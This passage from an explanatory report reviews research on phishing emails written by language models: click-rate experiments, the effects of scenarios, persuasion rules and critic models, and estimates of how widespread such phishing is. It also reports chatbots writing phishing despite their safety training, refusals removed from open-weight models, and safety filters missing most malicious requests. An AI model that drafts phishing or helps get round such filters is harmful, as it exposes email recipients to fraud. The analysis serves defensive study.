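Others argue that capable general-purpose models matter more. In the tests of login pages, the best commercial models did far better than the uncensored ones, which were all small. The Reuters test showed that well-known chatbots would write phishing emails despite their safety training. A criminal may therefore prefer a more capable model even if it sometimes refuses.

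Which view is right depends on the task. An ordinary phishing email doesn't require exceptional writing. Even GPT-3.5 and the small models in the German university's test got real employees to click. For such emails, an unrestricted model only has to be adequate, and its willingness is an advantage. Ability should matter more for harder tasks, such as researching a target accurately or answering awkward questions during a phone call.

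A model can also be both capable and unrestricted. Wan and colleagues' version of Llama 3 without safety training was one example, though Meta made it for testing. Other people can download a capable open-weight model and remove its refusals.

### What can refusals achieve?

Refusals by commercial chatbots can't stop people from producing basic phishing emails, because models that can write them are already available to download. Refusals can still slow attackers down and discourage people who are only mildly motivated.

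Refusals work better alongside other controls. A company that runs its own model can spot repeated suspicious requests and close the account. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scams, among others. Such a company can also fix a weakness for all its users at once. After Reuters told Google what Gemini had written, Google said it had retrained the model and added safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version, but not the copies that people already have.

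Wan and colleagues recommend that companies hosting Meta's models use monitoring and Llama Guard 3, a separate filter meant to recognise harmful requests and answers. But *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* tested the filter with its default settings and found that it flagged none of the paper's 1,750 malicious requests. Two other filters, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, flagged 12% and 19%.

Adding a written description of the attack raised detection to 93% for Llama Guard, 84% for ShieldGemma and 96% for WildGuard. These figures probably overstate how well the filters would work in a real service, because the researchers wrote the description to match the structure of their own requests. They also report no results for these filters on harmless requests, and a filter that flagged every request would have scored 100%. Someone running a private copy of a model could also leave the filter out.

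Refusals should therefore help most with tasks that only the best hosted models can do well, because an attacker who is refused has no equally good model to download. That protection lasts only until an open-weight model can do those tasks equally well.

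## How much does the way a model is prompted change the result?

A prompt is everything a user gives a model to work from. The shortest prompt for a phishing email names little more than the kind of message wanted. For the lure about an expired library card, a user could add a scenario (the library is closing unused accounts), rules of persuasion (mention a deadline) or facts about the target (the branch she visits). Outside the prompt, a second model can criticise the drafts, a person can edit them, or someone can train the model further on examples.

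To measure the effect of one of these additions, a researcher would keep everything else the same, send versions with and without it to comparable groups of people, and count the clicks. Very few studies come close to doing this.

### Sorting the methods

Chen and colleagues' review of the research on these methods is the most systematic so far. Their searches returned 10,400 records. They removed 3,800 from before 2018, because these predate models like GPT, and 4,624 duplicates. Two of them independently screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 1,976 papers, with fairly good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They kept 105, found six more by following citations, read all 111 and chose 56. To be included, a paper had to use a language model to generate phishing and give some detail on its methods, such as data or measurements. The review covers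 only text, so it leaves out research on how fake login pages look.

Chen and colleagues sort the methods by what the user controls:

| What the user controls | What can change |
| --- | --- |
| Request | The task, the scenario, the facts about the target and the course of the exchange with the model |
| Output | The wording, or the form of the message, such as a phone script instead of an email |
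| Workflow | A series of automatic steps, such as writing several drafts and choosing among them |
| Model | The model itself, through further training |

They divide these into nine narrower categories, some of which mainly concern getting past refusals or filters. The order is not a ranking, and one method can belong to several.

The same prompt can also give quite different results with different models. Chen and colleagues compared phishing messages that several models wrote from the same instructions, and found that 37% of GPT's messages and 84% of Gemini's directed the reader to a particular page or address. An addition to the prompt that improves one model's emails might therefore do little for another's.

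### Do rules of persuasion help?

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, compared GPT-4's emails with emails written by hand to a set of rules called the V-Triad. The rules come from a 2022 book by Arun Vishwanath, one of the study's authors, and concern three qualities:

- Credibility is whether the email looks legitimate.
- Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive it. A notice about a university's class schedule, for example, is relevant only to people at that university.
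- Customisability is whether the email and its links behave as the reader expects.

The researchers recruited 112 people in and around universities and randomly divided them into four equal groups. Each group received a different version of an email offering a coffee-shop gift card. People who didn't click received the same email again three days later.

| Version of the email | Click rate among everyone | Click rate without unresponsive people |
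| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 alone | 30% | 44% |
| Written by hand to the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

Heiding and colleagues report these results as ranges, such as 43–81%, because they calculated each rate in two ways; the ranges are not confidence intervals. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the emails that followed the test. The researchers suspected that the others seldom checked their email, so they calculated the rates again without anyone who had neither clicked nor answered.

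The lower rates are more trustworthy. The second calculation keeps everyone who clicked and removes only people who didn't, so it can only raise the rate. It may remove people the lure failed to fool, who read the first email, distrusted it, and then ignored the follow-up because it also offered a gift card.

The exclusions were also very uneven. The published rates imply that the second calculation dropped about a third each of the control and GPT-4 groups, an eighth of the V-Triad group and nearly half of the combined group. If these people just didn't read their email, random assignment should have spread them more evenly. The 81% click rate comes from only about 15 people.

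Heiding and colleagues conclude that the combination performed almost as well as the handwritten V-Triad email, or better. The second column supports this, but in the first column the combination is 26 percentage points behind. With about 28 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 1 point in the combination's favour to 47 points against it, so the two methods may be equally good, or the V-Triad email may be far better.

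Using the lower rates, the handwritten email clearly did better than both the control email (50 points, interval about 24 to 67) and GPT-4 alone (39 points, interval about 13 to 59). The combination's lead over the control email is borderline (24 points, interval about 0 to 45). Chance could easily explain GPT-4's lead over the control email (11 points, interval about −11 to 32) and the combination's lead over GPT-4 alone (13 points, interval about −10 to 37). The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons.

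### Were the rules in the prompt?

In this experiment, the researchers applied the V-Triad's rules themselves. They tried several requests and lengths until they were satisfied with the language, made sure that the email mentioned the recipient's university, and added a logo. Chen and colleagues say the experiment put the rules into the prompt, but the two requests printed in the paper, one for GPT-4 alone and one for GPT-4 with the V-Triad, are nearly identical, and neither includes the rules.

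The combined email differed from GPT-4's own in several ways at once, and most of them had little to do with what the model was told. GPT-4's own email didn't mention the university, although the request did, and that could account for part of the gap between the two. The combined email also asked students to sign in with their university account, which might have put some of them off and could help explain why it did worse than the handwritten email.

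Each version was also a single email in which only the recipient's name changed, so the results partly depend on how good that one draft was.

As in the team's 2026 study, the volunteers had signed up for targeted marketing emails, so the high click rates are weak evidence of how people respond to phishing in ordinary inboxes. They also expected a gift card for taking part, which made the offer less surprising. A footer identified the email as part of a research study, though only one participant mentioned it.

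The final version of *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* estimates that an attack on 112 people takes 590 minutes by hand and 127 minutes with the combination. Both estimates rely on the time participants spent on the sign-up survey as a stand-in for the time an attacker would need to gather the same information, and neither measures how much writing time GPT-4 saves.

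The same team's later experiment doesn't show whether the rules help either, because no group received emails that the model wrote from a plain request. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the emails for both model-written groups using a template of more than 2,000 characters that drew on the V-Triad and Cialdini's six principles. The paper also describes the V-Triad differently, as visibility, vulnerability and volatility, so the two experiments may not have applied quite the same rules.

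That experiment's fully automated emails had a 54% click rate, compared with 30% for GPT-4 alone in 2023. The later experiment used a longer prompt, but also a newer model, a different pretext and a profile of each recipient, and any of these could explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues list another such study, *How Well Does GPT Phish People?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), on emails designed to exploit cognitive biases. They report that the human-written emails were more effective, but not by how much. Building a known bias into a model's emails therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over a human writer.

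Such rules may work unevenly because the same tactic can attract one reader and alarm another. In the 2023 experiment, some participants clicked because they wanted the free gift card, while others distrusted the email because companies don't give things away. Francia and colleagues found a similar split in workers' comments on GPT-4o's emails. Of 82 comments about urgency, 43 were favourable and 39 unfavourable. Comments about rewards and favours were more positive, with 72 of 95 favourable. The workers chose what to comment on, and GPT-4o selected the tactics, so these counts don't measure how adding a deadline or a reward would change the click rate. They suggest, though, that a rule such as "create urgency" could put off about as many readers as it persuades.

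### Does a second model improve the drafts?

In *SpearBot*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write phishing emails and revise them in response to criticism from GPT-4 itself, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5. They produced 1,000 emails to 100 invented students and employees.

The researchers measured the critics' contribution only with an automated detector. It recognised 70.3% of the emails written without a critic, 59.4% of those written with GPT-4 as the only critic and 45.0% of those written with all three.

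Part of this drop follows from the design. The critics flagged drafts that looked like phishing, and one critic was the same version of GPT-4 that the detector used, so an email that passed this critic had already passed something close to the final test. The result shows that criticism changed the text in ways that affected GPT-4's classification, but it doesn't show whether human readers would find the revised emails more or less convincing.

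Qi and colleagues asked 20 people with a background in cybersecurity to rate 45 emails each: 15 of the finished emails, plus 15 phishing emails and 15 legitimate emails from a collection dating from 1998 to 2008. On a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 4 (very safe), the finished emails averaged 2.2, about the same as the legitimate ones, while the old phishing emails averaged 1.3.

The average of 2.2 is barely above the neutral midpoint, which suggests that the raters were more undecided than deceived, although the researchers conclude that their emails can significantly deceive people. Phishing emails from before 2009 are an easy benchmark, and the legitimate emails were just as old. Because the recipients were invented, no rater could notice a wrong detail about their own life or job. Most importantly, the raters saw no emails written without critics, so we can't tell from their scores whether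 the critics helped.

Three graduate students with backgrounds in cybersecurity also reviewed 100 of the emails to judge whether they would serve their purpose, and identified 93%, 89% and 95% of them as phishing. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that the emails work. But a careful recipient would also try to identify phishing, so the same figures could mean that the emails were easy to spot.

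Using critics also costs money. Only 11% of the emails passed the critics' review in the first round, and the average email cost 13 to 15 cents, compared with the 2 cents or so that Hazell paid for an email from GPT-4 in 2023. The newer estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that half the text processed was output, which cost three times as much as input. Still, an attacker would need more clicks to justify the extra expense, and nobody has measured whether using critics increases clicks.

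### Which additions affect people?

Chen and colleagues complain that researchers seldom compare an automated workflow with a matching single request, or with one that a person guides. Without this comparison, a study can show that a workflow produces many messages, but not that the messages are better. Qi and colleagues made such a comparison when they removed the critics, but they counted detections instead of clicks.

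The second complaint is that researchers often assume that fluent text is effective phishing. Most studies check whether the output resembles phishing, and fewer measure whether it gets an attacker what they want, such as clicks, passwords or payments. The table separates these two kinds of evidence for each addition.

| Addition | Effect on people | Effect on text, pages or detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
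| Scenario | Large: in one month, GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 22.8% of recipients with one pretext and 4.0% with another (Bethany and colleagues) | Not needed to establish the effect |
| Rules of persuasion | Unknown: no test isolates them | Unclear |
| Facts about the target | Moderate: intended clicks rose from 31.9% to 43.0% (Francia and colleagues) | More personal detail |
| Screenshot of a real page | Higher ratings for resemblance, but no test of deception (Ji and colleagues) | More logos |
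| Second model as critic | Unknown | Fewer detections by one detector (Qi and colleagues) |
| Human editing | No visible difference: 56% clicked with it and 54% without (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) | Mostly small changes of wording |
| Further training | Unknown: no click rates with and without it | Better-structured emails from small models (Czybik and colleagues) |

The choice of scenario has the largest observed effect, but the tests only compared scenarios with each other. None sent people both an email written from a bare request and one written from the same request with a scenario added. A model given a bare request has to invent a scenario anyway, so supplying one helps only if the user chooses a better scenario than the model would. The apparent sender usually changes with the scenario too, so it may account for part of the effect.

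Facts about the target have a smaller effect, and most of the evidence concerns real facts. A model that lacks them can make up plausible ones, as GPT-4 did for the 100 invented people in *SpearBot*. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether invented details work as well on real recipients, and propose comparing emails with no personal information, invented information and real information. If invented details worked equally well, an attacker could skip the research on each target. Equal success seems unlikely for details a recipient can easily check, such as a colleague's name, but more plausible for vague ones, such as an interest that many people in the same job share.

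## Are criminals sending phishing written by language models?

Criminals are almost certainly sending phishing written by language models, but it is hard to establish how much. An email contains no record of how its author wrote it, so researchers must infer this from the wording, and the police mostly rely on victims' suspicions.

### Half of spam, a seventh of business email fraud

The most careful estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, an email security company. The Internet Measurement Conference accepted their paper in 2025. They analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

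Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) uses emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to estimate how often its detectors were wrong. It assumes that people wrote nearly all of these emails, so when a detector flagged one as machine-written, it was probably a false alarm.

A known error rate makes it possible to correct a raw count. Suppose a detector flags a share q of today's emails, catches a share t of machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of human-written ones. If s is the true share of machine-written emails, then q = ts + f(1 − s), which gives

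s = (q − f) / (t − f)

With invented figures of q = 40%, t = 90% and f = 2%, the true share is about 43%. The older emails provide an estimate of f, and the researchers generated emails to see how many the detectors would catch. A detector that rarely raises false alarms but misses some machine-written text underestimates the true share, which is presumably why the researchers present their results as minimums.

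They estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests). Both shares had risen since ChatGPT's release, but the spam share rose much faster.

Neither figure is a percentage of phishing emails. Much spam is only unwanted advertising, and Barracuda gives no separate figure for emails that lead to fake login pages. In *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, Greenberg applies the 51% to "all malicious and spam emails", but 51% can't be right for business email compromise.

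The method also assumes that human writing hasn't changed since 2022. If a company writes an email with a model and a criminal copies it, a detector could flag the copy even though the criminal never used a model. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, which biases it in the other direction. If better writing helps emails get past filters, the machine-written share could be higher among those that reach people. The researchers also counted emails rather than senders, so a few large operations could account for much of the 51%.

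*Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal services built on language models, compared the services' output with 71 phishing emails collected from November 2022 onwards and could not attribute any of them to the services. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using models. A model can write the same lure in many ways, so a comparison with a few samples would miss most of the phishing it wrote. Criminals could also have used ordinary chatbots instead of these services.

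### Where does the 82.6% figure come from?

A much higher figure, that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI, circulates widely. It comes from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) and covers 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025. KnowBe4 sells email filters and security training. Its report says the emails "utilized AI", while its press release (KnowBe4, 2025) says they "exhibited some use of AI". Neither document explains how the company recognised AI, how many emails it examined or how often its method is wrong.

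"Some use of AI" could mean that a model wrote the whole email, corrected one sentence or made a picture. The report links AI closely to campaigns whose emails differ slightly from one another, but some of its examples are subject lines with random characters at the end, which a simple script can add without a language model.

KnowBe4 has also revised its figure for 2024. In March 2025, it reported that 73.8% of phishing emails in 2024 showed some use of AI. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) gives 79.9% for 2024 and 84% for 2025, and does not explain the revision. The revision is larger than the reported increase from 2024 to 2025, so a change in method could have produced that whole increase. The newest figure, for the six months before April 2026, is 85.8%. The report describes these attacks as "AI driven" in one place and as using AI "in some form" in another, and the headline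 of KnowBe4's press release uses the stronger wording.

Jack Chapman, who introduces both reports, was more sceptical when he worked for another email security company, Egress. In its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2023), he wrote that no person or tool could definitively tell whether a chatbot had written an attack. Many detectors needed at least 250 characters, and 44.9% of phishing emails were shorter than that. Another 26.5% had fewer than 500 characters, so he concluded that detectors would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of attacks.

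The shortness of phishing emails is probably less of an obstacle to detection now. KnowBe4 reports that the average phishing email grew from 497 characters in 2022 to 1,011, although many may still be short. Detectors may have improved too. But a detector of real phishing also has to recognize text from models it wasn't trained on, unlike the classifier that separated GPT-4's text messages from students'.

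The formula above shows why the error rate matters. If a detector catches 95% of machine-written emails and flags 82.6% of all phishing, the true share could be very different depending on its false alarms:

| Human-written emails wrongly flagged | True machine-written share |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 70% | 50% |

A false-alarm rate of 70% would be terrible for a text detector, but less surprising for a loose test of whether an email shows "some use of AI". No false-alarm rate has been published, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. The 82.6% figure may be roughly right, but it is weak evidence that language models write four in five phishing emails.

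### What can victims' complaints reveal?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025 than about any other crime (IC3, 2026). The table shows these complaints beside those that mentioned AI. The two groups can overlap, and the averages in the last two rows are calculated from the totals.

| 2025 complaints | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
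| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,699 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $215 million | about $1,100 |
| Mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million | about $39,900 |

The $215 million probably understates the damage from phishing. A stolen password can lead to a fraudulent transfer, which the victim may report as business email compromise. IC3 put losses in that category at $3 billion.

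The AI figures include all kinds of internet crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the losses came from investment scams. Even if the remaining $261 million or so all came from phishing and business email compromise, it would be only about 8% of the losses reported in those two categories.

AI may have played a part in more than 8% of them. In IC3's statistics, "AI Related" is an extra label, available only after someone has chosen another crime type. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* describes the total as covering schemes that referenced AI, so a case can go uncounted if the victim never suspected AI was involved. The FBI acknowledges that the figures may be too low.

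Victims can notice some uses of AI more easily than others. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists cloned voices and fake videos among the methods the FBI describes. A victim might realise later that a relative never made a call, but a well-written email gives no such clue. The people who sorted text messages by author did little better than guessing. Victims' reports could also overcount AI use. IC3 intends the label for tools that helped someone commit the crime, but a person who lost money on a fake AI trading scheme might also mention AI, regardless of who or what wrote the messages.

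Complaints about phishing have fallen since ChatGPT became popular. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) gives figures of nearly 300,000 for 2023 and 193,000 for 2024. This is some evidence against a large increase in phishing, but complaints could also have fallen because filters improved, or because victims became less likely to report attempts or recognised fewer of them.

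### What do AI companies and government agencies see?

A company that hosts a model can see its customers' requests, which are more direct evidence of authorship than the wording of an email. For example, OpenAI's bans on accounts linked to romance scams are evidence that fraudsters have used its models. But the bans don't show how many messages reached anyone or whether they worked. The company also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

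Criminals can also buy tools from one another. KnowBe4's researchers found AI toolkits for cybercrime on sale for $4.73 to $3,000. The listings suggest that sellers expect demand, but they don't show how many people bought the tools or whether the tools work as advertised.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that the warning concerned AI agents running software originally designed to test an organisation's defences. The agents exploited known weaknesses in computer systems faster and more cheaply than before. The announcement is evidence that criminals are adopting AI, but it doesn't measure how many phishing messages they write with it.

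The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI will make social engineering, the manipulation of people through methods such as phishing, more efficient and larger in scale, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects attackers' goals to stay much the same.

### Cheaper fraud or a different kind of fraud?

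Models may mainly help criminals do what they already did, with less work and better grammar. The analysis of real emails supports this. Barracuda reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones, but conveyed about the same urgency. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

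The researchers also found several reworded versions of the same spam email. Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording worked best, as marketers do. That would be a more sophisticated use of models, but the variants alone don't establish it, because a spammer might reword an email only to get past filters that block repeated text. Testing would be more likely if senders had dropped the less successful versions and kept the others.

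Hazell offers the other reading, that models make it worthwhile to tailor fraud to ordinary people. The best support for this comes from experiments. Czybik and colleagues tailored thousands of emails for about 3 cents each, and Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. These results show that this kind of fraud could be profitable, but they don't show that criminals are doing it.

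According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*, lures frequently mention the target's job, managers or social media activity, and 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, asking for a reply or a routine business action. Language models may have written some of these emails, but people could have written them too, since fraudsters looked up their targets long before language models. The personal details would point to language models only if the share of emails containing them had grown since 2022, especially among emails to people not worth researching by hand. Barracuda reports comparisons of formality, grammar and urgency, but not of how much information emails contain about their recipients.

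Overall volumes don't show which reading is right either, because they don't record who or what wrote the messages. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* counted 853,244 phishing attacks in the last quarter of 2025, 4% fewer than in the quarter before. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) recorded a 40% rise in text-message phishing over one quarter and an 88% rise in business email compromise involving wire transfers. The average amount requested in those transfers rose 45%, to $61,732. Better-written or better-tailored messages could have contributed to these increases, but so could a few busy gangs.

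For the period up to April 2025, the first reading fits the evidence better. Tailoring should be most profitable in business email compromise, where one convincing message can bring in tens of thousands of dollars. Yet models had written far less of it than of ordinary spam, perhaps because fraudsters already had good reasons to write these emails carefully themselves. The estimate is 20 months old, and both the models and the tools for gathering information about people have improved since.
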